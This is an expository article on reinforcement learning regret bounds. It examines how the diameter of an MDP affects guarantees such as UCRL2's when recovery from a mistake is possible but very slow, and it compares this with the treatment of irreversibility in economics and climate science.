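# Recovery that is possible but very costly: regret bounds in environments with a very large diameter

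## Learning without resets: regret, connected environments and the diameter

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards that follow its actions. Much of the theory consists of regret bounds, which are upper limits on the reward an agent loses because it has to learn while it acts. In many settings the agent starts afresh after a fixed number of steps, as a chess program does after each game, so no mistake lasts. An agent that is never reset has no such protection. The standard regret bounds for such an agent grow with the diameter of the environment, which is roughly the longest time it could take to get from one state to another by the fastest route. The same theorem applies whether a mistake takes ten steps to undo or a billion, but with a billion the bound may be too large to guarantee anything within a time span that matters.

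### Reward, gain and regret

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions per state. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Theorists usually scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The agent sees its current state but does not know the probabilities in advance.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one fixed action for each state. The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step, and the optimal gain is the highest gain of any policy. Regret after T steps is T times the optimal gain, minus the reward the learner collected in those steps. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner (2008) used this measure of learning in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, and Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) still use it in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon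 MDPs*.

Suppose an agent can work in one of two workshops, A and B. Each step of work earns a reward of 0.6 in A and 0.8 in B, and moving between them takes one step with a reward of 0. The optimal gain is 0.8, since the best plan is to go to B and stay there. A learner that works in A for 100 steps, moves, and works in B for the remaining 899 of its first 1,000 steps collects 60 + 0 + 719.2 = 779.2 against a benchmark of 800. Its regret is 20.8 and stays there as long as the learner keeps working in B. A learner that starts in A and never tries moving loses 0.2 at every step, so its regret is linear in the number of steps T, reaching 200 after 1,000 steps and 2,000 after 10,000. Theorists want sublinear regret, which means that regret divided by T shrinks towards zero and the learner's average reward approaches the optimal gain.

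### Two untried actions and one life

Two environments are enough to prove that no learner can have sublinear regret in every MDP. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes an environment in which action α leads to "hell", with reward 0 forever, and action β leads to "heaven", with reward 1 forever. A second environment is identical except that α and β are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before its first move. Whichever action it picks, its regret after T steps is T in one environment and 0 in the other.

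Choosing at random does not prevent linear regret. An agent that picks α with probability p has expected regret pT in one environment and (1−p)T in the other. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, give the same figure for an agent that knows the entire layout except which action is which.

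Caution fails too. If we add a third action, "wait", which gives a reward of 1/2 and changes nothing, an agent that waits forever never enters hell. But it loses 1/2 at every step compared with the heaven it could have reached, and waiting teaches it nothing about the other two actions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*: an unexplored action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

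Hell is a trap, meaning a state or set of states from which no policy can still reach the optimal gain. Maillard and colleagues (2019) argue in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* that real tasks usually contain such traps, where a single bad action permanently confines the learner to a poor region.

One response is to measure regret differently. Zamir and colleagues also study γ-regret, which compares the learner at each step with the best it could still do from its current state, discounting later rewards. γ-regret can grow sublinearly with no assumption about how the environment is connected. But no reward is available in hell, so an agent that enters hell on its first step has a total γ-regret of less than 1, however long it stays. Plaut and colleagues object to such measures because an agent in hell counts as a success. Regret against the optimal gain keeps growing while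 the agent is in hell, which makes it the better measure for questions about recovery. Using it requires another way to deal with traps, such as prior knowledge of what is dangerous, outside help or, most commonly, an assumption that the agent can recover from any error.

### Which states lead to which

The recovery assumption is usually stated as a condition on how the MDP's states are connected. An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. The two workshops are communicating because the agent can always move back. In *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, Tuynman and Ortner (2022) describe the condition as assuming that an agent can always recover from taking a wrong action once.

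A weakly communicating MDP has one communicating set of states, which no action leaves, plus possibly some states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Suppose a robot starts in a crate, where every action leads to workshop A, and no action leads back. Leaving the crate is irreversible but harmless, since the robot can still earn 0.8 per step. Designers create such states without meaning to. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of Breakout, the video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A wall with a hole in its middle is a valid state, and a game could begin there, but play that starts from a solid wall never produces it.

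Multichain MDPs may contain several regions with no way between them, and heaven and hell is the smallest interesting case. The optimal gain in a multichain MDP can depend on where the agent is, whereas in a weakly communicating MDP it is the same from every state. Separate regions are not enough to make a trap. If hell had the same optimal gain as heaven, the agent could choose either door and lose nothing. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of stirring cream into coffee, which nobody can undo but few people regret. The paper calls a multichain MDP "irrecoverable" only when its components differ in optimal gain. Whether a region is a trap therefore depends on rewards as well as connections, while the diameter depends only on connections.

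### The diameter

Suppose an action leads out of a state with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Let m be the average number of steps until the agent gets out if it keeps taking this action. The agent always takes one step, and with probability 1−p it then faces the same wait again, so m = 1 + (1−p)m, which gives m = 1/p. If p is one in a thousand, getting out takes a thousand steps on average, but the wait varies widely, and about 37% of agents are still in the state after the thousandth step.

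In a larger MDP the travel time from one state to another depends on the policy. The diameter, D, uses the fastest policy for each trip and then looks for the slowest trip:

D = max over ordered pairs s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies π of the expected number of steps from s to s′ under π )

The minimum assumes that the agent already knows the environment and is trying only to reach the target state. The maximum is over ordered pairs of states because leaving a state may take far longer than reaching it. Both workshops have a diameter of 1.

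In *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), as in most of the recent literature, "communicating" means that the diameter is finite, however large. An exit only needs a probability above zero to satisfy this condition, so one in a billion is enough. An MDP with D = 10 therefore belongs to the same class as one with D = 1,000,000,000.

An infinite diameter doesn't always mean there is a trap, either. The robot can never return to its crate, so D is infinite, but it can still reach everything of value. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) handles such cases with a measure built from the diameter of the communicating part and the longest expected time to reach that part from outside.

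Since D counts steps and ignores reward, it also treats getting into a state and getting out of it alike. Suppose the move from workshop B back to A works only one time in a thousand. The diameter rises from 1 to 1,000, but an agent that knows the rewards is unaffected because it has no reason to go back. If instead the move from A to B is the unreliable one, the diameter is again 1,000, but each attempt gives a reward of 0 while the benchmark gets 0.8, so reaching B adds 800 to the regret on average instead of 0.8. Auer and colleagues use a similar two-state MDP in their proof that some regret is unavoidable. One state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the slowest trip, which determines the diameter, is from the rewarding state to the other.

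The version with the unreliable move to B also shows that an agent can have regret even when it has nothing left to learn. Tuynman and Ortner note that T times the optimal gain can differ from the best expected reward over T steps by an amount of order D. For example, an agent in workshop A that knows all the rules and has 100 steps left does best to stay and collect 60. Each attempt to move gives up 0.6 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning 0.2 more at every later step, which is worthwhile only if more than about 3,000 steps remain. The benchmark is 100 times the optimal gain of 0.8, or 80, so the agent has a regret of 20.

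### What the diameter replaced

When Auer and colleagues introduced the diameter D, they argued that exploration may carry a learner into a bad part of the MDP. The learner may then need about D steps to reach a good part again, and may lose up to one unit of reward at each step. They concluded that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting regret bounds. Later authors often cite the fuller journal version, which has the same title (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010).

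Earlier guarantees relied on more demanding quantities. E3 and R-Max required a mixing time as input, which is the number of steps before the average reward of an optimal policy comes within ε of the optimal gain. In some MDPs of diameter D this is about D/ε, so it grows as ε shrinks. Other work used travel times under less helpful policies. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) compares three versions of travel time. D allows a different policy for each trip between states, D_opt requires a single reward-optimal policy for all trips, and D_worst is the time of the slowest trip under the worst policy, so D ≤ D_opt ≤ D_worst.

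In the original workshops, D is 1 while D_worst and D_opt are both infinite. D_worst is infinite because a policy of always working never leaves A, and D_opt is infinite because every optimal policy stays in B once it gets there. A bound in terms of D is therefore finite in this harmless environment, where a bound in terms of either alternative would be infinite. Bartlett and Tewari later proposed two quantities that are never larger than D and often smaller, the one-way diameter and the bias span.

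### How to read a regret bound

Auer and colleagues proved that their algorithm UCRL2 has regret Õ(DS√(AT)) with probability 1−δ in any communicating MDP. O(f) means "at most some constant times f", with the same constant for every MDP and every T. The tilde means the formula also leaves out logarithmic factors, which grow very slowly. In lower bounds, Ω(f) means "at least some constant times f".

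This shorthand is useful for comparing rates of growth. When T grows a hundredfold, √T grows tenfold, so a bound proportional to √T allows a tenth of the former loss per step. The shorthand is much less useful for showing when a guarantee begins to matter. A regret bound of 1,000√T is sublinear, but it is smaller than T only when T is above a million. Below that, it guarantees nothing, because no learner can lose more than T in T steps when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

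The phrase "with probability 1−δ" refers to whole runs of the learner. Whoever runs UCRL2 chooses δ beforehand. With δ = 0.05, the chance that a run exceeds the bound is at most 5%, and the theorem does not limit the regret of a run that does. A smaller δ raises the bound relatively little, because δ appears in the full bound only inside the square root of log(T/δ). At T = 1,000,000, reducing δ by a factor of 50,000, from 0.05 to 0.000001, raises the bound by about 28%.

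The diameter is not inside a logarithm like this. It multiplies the whole expression, so if the slowest trip takes a thousand times longer, the bound becomes a thousand times weaker, even if the learner never needs to make that trip. When is slow recovery as bad as no recovery at all? And is there a measure of how much reward the learner loses while recovering, rather than only of how long the slowest trip takes?

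## A pit with a slow exit: when slow recovery amounts to a trap

We can determine exactly whether slow recovery is as bad as no recovery in an environment with two states, a good state G and a pit P. In G, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the agent in G, while "test" also gives 1/2 but moves the agent to P. In P, every action gives a reward of 0 and returns the agent to G with probability ε. The optimal gain is 1/2, since an agent in G can stay there forever. Getting into P takes one step and getting out takes 1/ε steps on average, so the diameter is 1/ε. The environment is communicating for any ε above zero, but P is a trap if ε is zero.

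### The cost of one fall

Suppose an agent has just fallen into P and has T steps left. It loses 1/2 for each step that it begins in P, and the chance that it is still there after k steps is (1−ε)^k. Its expected loss is therefore

1/2 × [1 + (1−ε) + (1−ε)² + … + (1−ε)^(T−1)] = (1−(1−ε)^T) / (2ε)

In a true trap the agent would lose T/2, which is everything it could still have earned. Dividing the first loss by the second gives the share of attainable reward that the agent loses in the pit. When ε is small, (1−ε)^T is very close to e^(−εT), and the share is about

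(1−e^(−x)) / x, where x = εT

The number x is the time left divided by the average recovery time. If ε is one in a million and each step takes one second, the average recovery time is 11.6 days, and the formula gives these values:

| x | Time left | Chance of never getting out | Share of attainable reward lost | Expected loss in the pit | Loss in a true trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8 hours | 99% | 0.995 | 4,975 | 5,000 |
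| 0.1 | 28 hours | 90% | 0.95 | 47,600 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 11.6 days | 37% | 0.63 | 316,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 116 days | 0.005% | 0.10 | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 100 | 3.2 years | practically 0 | 0.01 | 500,000 | 50,000,000 |

The environment is the same in every row. With 2.8 hours left, the agent loses almost as much as it would in a trap, while with three years left it loses 1% of what it could have earned. The expected loss in the pit levels off at 1/(2ε), or 500,000, but the loss in a trap keeps growing with the time left. Individual outcomes vary widely around these averages. At x = 1, 37% of agents never get out and lose everything, and the rest lose about 42% on average.

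We can also fix the time left at one year and vary ε. With ε at one in a million, the agent loses about 3% of its attainable reward. With ε at one in a billion, the average recovery takes 32 years and the agent loses 98%. But if the agent takes a thousand steps per second, it again loses only 3% in the billion-step pit. P is a near-trap if the agent can still reach the optimal gain from it, but only after a time comparable to or longer than the horizon that matters. Whether P is a near-trap therefore depends on the ratio of the horizon to the recovery time, which a diameter of a billion steps doesn't determine by itself.

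As a rough rule, an agent loses at least 95% of what it would lose in a trap if the time it has left is less than a tenth of the average recovery time, and less than 5% if the time left is more than twenty times the average. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 200, and any line drawn between them to separate near-traps from ordinary setbacks is arbitrary.

Losing a large share of the remaining reward doesn't always mean losing much reward, though. An agent that falls into the pit 100 steps before the end loses nearly all its remaining reward, but that is only 50. The pit is also a harsh case because it gives no reward. If it gave 0.49 per step, an agent that never got out would lose only 2%.

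### How likely must success be?

An agent that knew where "test" leads would never choose it, but a learner might, because an untried action could lead somewhere better. Suppose the learner believes that "test" leads with probability q to a state with a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise to the pit. If the test succeeds, the learner gains 1/2 per step for the remaining T steps, or T/2 in total. If it fails, the learner loses s × T/2, where s is the share in the table. The test is worthwhile on average if q is greater than s/(1+s).

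If failure leads to a true trap, s is 1 and the learner needs a better than even chance of success. For the pit, the required chance is 49% at x = 0.1, 39% at x = 1, 9% at x = 10 and 1% at x = 100. A learner with 28 hours left should therefore be almost as cautious about the million-step pit as about a trap, but one with three years left should accept a gamble with a 2% chance of success.

Suppose G has n untried actions, all of which lead to P. If the learner doesn't know how the actions are related, falling in after trying one gives it no information about the others. It has to fall in n times to rule them all out, which takes n/ε steps on average and adds n/(2ε) to its regret if it runs long enough to finish. With ε at one in a million and one step per second, a hundred tests take 3.2 years and a thousand take 32 years. When outcomes are random, the learner may need to try each action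 several times, and the total grows in proportion.

The loss now depends on the horizon divided by n recovery times. A learner with ten times the average recovery time left loses 10% of its attainable reward if it tests one such action. If it tests ten, one after another, it loses about 87%, because it spends most of its remaining time recovering. In a true trap, the number of untried actions makes no difference, because the learner never gets to test a second one. A learner that knows its horizon can lose less by testing fewer actions, but then it never finds out whether one of the others was better.

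### Which limit comes first

The pit has no single answer for "very long horizons and very slow exits". If we hold ε fixed and let T grow without limit, the share of reward lost falls to 0, however small ε is. If we hold T fixed and let ε shrink to zero, the share rises to 1. Taking both limits therefore gives different results in different orders:

- T → ∞ first, then ε → 0: the share lost is 0
- ε → 0 first, then T → ∞: the share lost is 1

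If T grows in proportion to 1/ε, x stays constant and so does the share. The share is 0.63 when x = 1, and it can be any number between 0 and 1, depending on x.

Long-run average reward is calculated by letting T go to infinity while ε stays fixed. An agent that starts in P and stays in G once it gets out therefore has a gain of 1/2 for every ε above zero, and a gain of 0 when ε is zero. If ε is 10^(−30) and each step takes one second, the average wait is more than two trillion times the age of the universe, but the agent's gain is the same as if it had never fallen in. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, describe this as a general weakness of the criterion, which is highly sensitive to small changes in the MDP because it is asymptotic. They note that the problem is less visible with a finite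 horizon or with discounting, but that average reward has the advantage of not requiring a choice of horizon or discount factor.

With discounting, each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1. Choosing γ also determines how slow a recovery must be before it counts as a trap. An agent that falls into the pit loses a share of about 1/(1+x) of its discounted reward, where x is now ε/(1−γ), so 1/(1−γ) takes the place of the horizon. If ε is one in a million and γ is 0.999999, the share is one half. As ε shrinks to zero, the share rises to 1 without a jump.

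The problem arises when theorists describe only how regret grows. Regret itself measures the loss after a definite number of steps, so it doesn't have this problem. An agent that tests once and then stays in G has an expected regret of at most 1/(2ε), however long it lives. This is constant regret, a better growth rate than the √T of the usual bounds. But if ε is one in a million, the same agent has lost 95% of its attainable reward 100,000 steps after the fall. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second is useful for an agent that lives for 100,000 steps.

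### Absolute and graded irreversibility

Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether irreversibility is a category or a matter of degree. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the classic treatment of it as a category. In its example, as recounted in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008), the authorities can either preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging, but they don't yet know what each choice is worth. Since logging would destroy the forest for good, it is worth paying something to wait for better information. Claude Henry, also in 1974, reached the same conclusion for all-or-nothing investments.

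Suppose, for example, that logging a forest earns 10 in each of two periods. Preserving it is worth 8 in the first period and either 0 or 18 in the second, with equal chances, and the owner learns which only after the first period. Preserving the forest for both periods is worth 8 + 9 = 17 on average, so logging at once looks better, at 20. But an owner who waits can still log in the second period if preservation turns out to be worth nothing, so waiting is worth 8 + (10 + 18)/2 = 22 on average.

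Suppose the owner in the same example can restore a logged forest between the two periods at a cost of c. Logging first is then worth 24 − c/2 as long as c is below 8, so the owner should log at once if c is less than 4 and wait if it is more. Above 8, restoration costs more than it brings in, so for this decision a forest that costs 9 to restore is no different from one that is gone forever. As in the pit, however, the threshold depends on the horizon. If the restored forest went on being worth 18 a period for ten periods, while logging still earned 10, restoration would be worth up to 80, and the owner should readily pay 9 for it.

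Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, recalls that when he and John Krutilla first argued that irreversibility mattered, some economists replied that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards. Others replied that nothing is, because enough technique and resources can undo any decision or supply a substitute. This second view was perhaps the dominant one. Fisher held that the distinction was still meaningful, but several of his examples are slow recoveries. For instance, a mature forest may need centuries to grow back after clear-cutting, and hardy grasses may take its place first.

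The pit helps to separate the two replies. An agent that gets out can again earn 1/2 per step, but it never regains the reward it missed, because staying in G only keeps pace with the benchmark. Every past loss is irreversible in this sense. A pit differs from a trap because the agent can return to G.

Investment theory made the graded view precise. *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (Abel and Eberly, 1996) studies a firm that can buy capital at one price and sell it only at a lower one. If the two prices are equal, the firm can reverse any purchase for free, and if the resale price is zero, it gains nothing by selling. Between these extremes, the firm buys when an extra unit of capital would bring in enough, sells when the last unit brings in too little, and otherwise does nothing. Abel and Eberly calculated that even when the price gap is small, the costs on which the firm bases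 its decisions are closer to those under complete irreversibility than to those under free reversal. *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility* (Baley and Blanco, 2025) also models irreversibility as a gap between purchase and resale prices.

A firm spends money to reverse a decision, while an agent in the pit spends time. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) allows for both. It treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as an absolute end point. The cost of revoking an action measures how revocable it is, and that cost changes over time. The expected loss (1−(1−ε)^T)/(2ε) is such a cost, and it depends on how much time the agent has left. At its end point, ε = 0, the pit is a trap. Sunstein also suggests that there may be "a continuum, not a dichotomy", in which the useful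 question is how much a reversal costs.

Climate scientists have come closest to using the ratio of horizon to recovery time. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 articles that made substantive use of these concepts and finds that about three quarters gave no explicit definition. It distinguishes a categorical sense, as in extinction, from a relative one, in which a change is irreversible only on some timescale. It also quotes two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's fifth assessment report compared the recovery time with the time taken to reach the disturbed state, while its sixth compared the recovery time with "the time scale of interest".

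Falling into the pit takes a single step, so the earlier test would class it as irreversible even if the exit probability were one in a thousand and the agent had a billion steps left. The later test does so only when x is well below 1. It also requires someone to choose a timescale, and that choice can change the classification. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than 100 years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. If a harm lasted 1,000 years on average and, like a stay in the pit, had a constant chance of ending at each step, it would destroy about 95% of the value at stake over 100 years and about 10% over 10,000 years.

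Real recoveries may not have a constant rate like the pit's. The surface of the ocean takes up carbon dioxide within decades, but the deep ocean takes it up far more slowly. Fisher describes an early version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, in which the gas left the atmosphere at a single fixed rate, which implied a return to the pre-industrial level within a thousand years. According to one calculation Fisher cites, the concentration after a thousand years would still be nearly three times that level. An estimate of ε from the first, fast part of a recovery can therefore make x look much too large.

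### Reasons to keep traps separate

The main argument for treating traps as a separate category is that an agent in a slow pit gets out if it lives long enough, while an agent in a trap can never correct its mistake. Learning theory makes the same distinction. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* lets the learner request outside information because some environments contain traps.

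The lower rows of the table support this argument. At x = 10, nearly every agent gets out, with about 90% of its time left on average, and can use what it learned from the fall. But at x = 0.01, 99% of agents never get out, and those that do have spent half of their remaining time in the pit on average. At that value, the pit prevents later corrections almost as completely as a trap would. The argument is therefore wrong about what happens to an agent with a known, short horizon.

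The case for distinguishing a slow exit from a trap is stronger when the environment can change. Someone outside might find a way to make the exit a hundred times more likely, which would cut the average recovery from 11.6 days to 2.8 hours. The same multiplication would have no effect in a trap, where the probability of exit is zero. An outsider might also create an exit from a trap, but that requires more than improving an existing one.

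Slow recovery can also include permanent losses. Buhr and colleagues point out that ice may return on a geological timescale after the species that depended on it have died out. If those species matter, the original state can never be reached again, so the formula should not use the ice sheet's recovery time. Such an environment contains a trap, even though much of it recovers.

The best reason to keep the categories apart is that an agent may not know how long it will last. Suppose an agent in the million-step pit has a 99% chance of lasting another 100,000 steps, or 28 hours, and a 1% chance of lasting a billion, or 32 years. It is almost certainly in a near-trap. Its expected loss is about 52,000, while in a true trap it would be about 5 million, nearly a hundred times as much. The difference comes almost entirely from the 1% chance of a long life. An agent with a short, fixed deadline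 can treat the pit as a trap, but if an agent that might last far longer than it expects did the same, it would badly underestimate how much worse a true trap is.

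## What the published bounds promise about the pit

An agent that falls into the pit once and then stays in G loses about D/2 on average, or 500,000 units of reward when the diameter D is one million. A general-purpose learner may do worse, because it must handle every communicating MDP, including those in which "test" is the best action. The standard guarantee for such a learner is the regret bound for UCRL2. At this diameter and one step per second, the bound is vacuous for the first 13 billion years, and the slow exit accounts for only a tiny part of that time.

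### How UCRL2 chooses its actions

UCRL2 counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It also records the average reward and how often each next state followed. It then puts a margin of error around these averages. If N is the count for an action, t is the current step and log is the natural logarithm, Auer and colleagues use these margins:

- for the average reward: √(7·log(2SAt/δ) / (2N))
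- for the probabilities of the next state: √(14·S·log(2At/δ) / N)

The second margin limits the sum of the absolute differences between the true probabilities and the observed frequencies. Ignoring the slowly growing logarithm, both margins halve each time N quadruples. Any MDP that fits within all the margins counts as plausible, and the margins are wide enough that the true MDP is very likely to be one of them.

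UCRL2 picks the plausible MDP with the highest optimal gain and follows the best policy for it, a strategy called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". If the chosen model is about right, the learner earns close to the optimal gain. If the model is wrong, the learner earns less than predicted, but it also collects data on the actions for which the model was inaccurate, so the margins around them shrink. The strategy is sensible when each such error uses up a few steps, but in the pit a single error can use up a million.

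The learner keeps its policy for a whole episode, which ends when the count for some action in some state has doubled. It then recalculates the margins and picks a new policy. This doubling rule limits the number of episodes in T steps to at most about SA·log₂(8T/(SA)). With two states, two actions and one step per second, that is at most about 238 episodes in 13 billion years. The proof relies on episodes being rare because each change of policy can add as much as D to the regret.

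### Where the diameter enters the proof

Let u(s) be the most reward that an agent can expect in a fixed number of steps if it starts in state s and the favourable model is true. Auer and colleagues show that u differs by at most D between any two states. An agent in state X can travel to any other state Y in at most D steps on average and then follow the best plan from there. It misses at most D units of reward on average along the way, so u(X) is at least u(Y) − D.

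This limit turns errors about probabilities into errors about reward. If the learner underestimates the chance of ending up in P by 0.01, and P is worth D less than G, its prediction is too high by 0.01 × D. The proof allows for an error of this kind at every step, equal to the current margin times D. The margins shrink in proportion to 1/√N, and adding up 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N gives about 2√N. Over all SA pairs of a state and an action, these sums come to at most a constant times √(SAT). The formula for the margin contributes another √S, and the result is the full bound. With probability at least 1−δ, for every starting state and every T above 1,

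regret ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ))

In the pit, the limit on u is too high by only a factor of two, since G is worth about D/2 more than P. Most of the slack comes from the allowance that the proof adds at every step. Once the learner has settled on "stay", it has seen that action lead back to G every time, and the action also leads back to G in the most favourable plausible model, so the error about where "stay" leads is zero. The proof still adds the margin times D for each of those steps, because it has to cover MDPs in which the error is that large.

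### When the guarantee begins

The bound is informative once it is smaller than T. Dividing both sides by √T and squaring them gives the condition

T > 34² · D² · S² · A · log(T/δ)

For S = A = 2 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 9,248 · D² · log(20T). Since T appears on both sides, we can start from a guess and substitute repeatedly. With D = 10, a guess of 20 million gives 924,800 × 19.8, or 18.3 million. Putting 18.3 million back in gives 18.2 million, and further rounds barely change it. The same method gives the other rows:

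| Diameter | Average cost of one fall | Steps until the bound is below T | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.8 × 10^7 | 211 days |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 8,600 years |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 4.0 × 10^17 | 13 billion years |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 5.3 × 10^23 | 17 quadrillion years |

If recovery takes a thousand times longer, a fall causes a thousand times more regret, but the time before a guarantee applies grows more than a millionfold because it depends on the square of the diameter D.

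At the end of that wait, the theorem rules out only a loss of one unit per step, which no learner could suffer in the pit because the optimal gain there is 1/2. The bound takes slightly more than four times as long to fall below T/2. Auer and colleagues also derive the time after which the average loss per step is below a chosen level. When D is one million, their formula gives 3.7 × 10^20 steps, or about 12 trillion years, for a loss of 0.05 per step, a tenth of the optimal gain. An agent that fell once at the start and then stayed in G would reach the same average after 116 days.

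### How often UCRL2 would fall

The comparison with an agent that learns from a single fall is generous, because UCRL2 would fall many times. We can estimate how many from its margins. The absolute differences between two sets of probabilities sum to at most 2, which is the distance between "always leads to P" and "always leads to G". With S = A = 2 and δ = 0.05, the margin for "test" stays above 2 until the learner has tried it about 7·log(80t) times. Until then, UCRL2 treats a model in which "test" never leads to P as plausible, even if every test so far has led there.

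In the most favourable version of this model, "test" also gives a reward of 1 per step. The learner soon finds that "stay" gives only about 1/2, so it tests again whenever it gets back to G. With a diameter of one million, it falls into the pit about 160 times before it stops testing. It could fall up to twice as often, because it doesn't change its policy until an episode ends. Getting out 160 times takes about five years, during which the learner loses about 80 million units of reward. After that, tests are rare because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of t, reaching about 310 after 13 billion years.

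UCRL2 earns almost nothing in this pit for the first five years. After 50 years it has lost between a tenth and a quarter of what it could have earned, and that share keeps falling. The theorem doesn't guarantee any reward until billions of years later.

### Is the bound or the problem at fault?

A bound can be vacuous because no learner could do much better, rather than because the proof is weak. Whether this is true in the pit depends on how T compares with D. We can compare the pit with a twin that is identical except that P gives a reward of 1 instead of 0. The best policy in the twin tests at every opportunity and has a gain of almost 1. A learner can't tell the two environments apart until its first test.

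If T is well below D, the learner faces the same dilemma as with heaven and hell. A learner that tests at once loses almost T/2 in the pit, and one that never tests loses almost T/2 in the twin. Whatever the learner does, its expected losses in the two add up to almost T/2, so its expected loss in at least one of them is nearly T/4 or more. This loss comes from the problem itself, so no better algorithm or proof could remove it.

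Once T is well above D, a learner that tests once loses only a small share of its reward in the pit and almost nothing in the twin. UCRL2 needs longer because it falls into the pit so often, but it too keeps most of its reward once T is above roughly a thousand times D. The bound, however, remains vacuous until T is about D²S²A times the constants and logarithms in the condition above. If D is one million, this second range runs from months or years to billions of years, and the slow exit explains very little of it.

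When T is larger still, the bound is informative but far too high. After 10^20 steps with the same diameter, it allows a loss of 6.7 × 10^18, about 7% of T. By then UCRL2 would have fallen into the pit a few hundred times and lost a few hundred million, tens of billions of times less than the bound allows.

But UCRL2's bound has to hold for every MDP with the same S, A and D as the pit and its twin, and some of those MDPs are much harder to learn.

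### The hardest MDP of a given diameter

Auer and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Take any learning algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20·log_A(S), and any T of at least DSA. Then there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the learner's expected regret after T steps is at least

0.015·√(DSAT)

The MDP in the proof consists of many copies of a two-state environment. One state gives a reward of 0 and the other gives a reward of 1. In the state with reward 1, every action returns the agent to the state with reward 0 with probability 4/D. In the state with reward 0, nearly every action moves the agent to the state with reward 1 with the same probability. In one of the copies, one action has a slightly higher probability of making this move. Further actions connect the copies in a tree, so the agent can move between them and look for the better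 action.

For S = A = 10, D = 1,000,000 and T = 100,000,000, there are five copies with four candidate actions each. Nineteen of the 20 candidates succeed 4.00 times in a million tries, and the other succeeds 4.18 times. A learner spends about half its time in states with reward 0, so it sees about 200 successes in total, or 10 per candidate, which is too few to detect a difference of 4.5%. It would need on the order of 100 million tries per candidate, by the estimate in Auer and colleagues' shorter conference paper.

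The proof sets the size of the advantage in proportion to √(SA/(DT)), which shrinks as T grows. This is a compromise, because a larger advantage would be easier to find and the learner would lose less reward by missing a smaller one. The learner loses reward at a rate proportional to D times the advantage, which adds up to a constant times √(DSAT) over T steps.

The constant 0.015 appears too high. In this example the theorem gives a regret of at least 1.5 million, but a learner that never found the better action would lose only about 1.2 million. The calculation in the proof yields 0.015√((D/4) × 20 × T), which is about 340,000. Correcting the constant would not change the rate √(DSAT).

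In this hard MDP, the learner gets information slowly because nearly every try fails whichever action it picks, whereas a single test in the pit shows where the action leads. The hard MDP's actions are also almost equally good, while in the pit "stay" is far better than "test". The two environments can still have the same diameter because D measures only travel time.

The hard MDP in the theorem can depend on the learner and T, so the theorem doesn't imply that regret grows like √T in any one MDP, or that every MDP with a large diameter is hard. It also doesn't cover the pit, which has too few states and actions. Even a large environment with an enormous diameter can be easy to learn if it has enough structure, as some queues do.

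The two theorems leave a wide gap for general MDPs. In the example with 100 million steps, the lower bound is at most 1.5% of T, while UCRL2's upper bound is 50 trillion, or 500,000 times T. Auer and colleagues suspected that their lower bound had the right dependence on S and D. If so, better algorithms or proofs could close most of the gap.

### What sharper bounds buy

Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, largely confirmed this suspicion for very large T. They proved a regret bound of

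491·√(SADT·log(S³A²T·log(T)/δ))

This bound matches the lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. They also found an error in Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia's earlier proof of a bound of order D√(SAT).

The improvement from D to √D is valuable when D is large, because the time until the bound falls below T grows in proportion to D instead of D². With S = A = 20 and D at one million, Zhang and Ji's formula falls below T at 5.6 × 10^15 steps, compared with 4.7 × 10^20 for UCRL2. At one step per second, that is about 180 million years instead of 15 trillion.

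But the corollary doesn't apply that early. It has a burn-in, meaning a number of steps that must pass before the stated bound holds. In the proof, T has to be at least twice the largest of several expressions, one of which is

(136·D³·S·√(Aκ))^8, where κ = log(44·S²A²·T·log(T)/δ)

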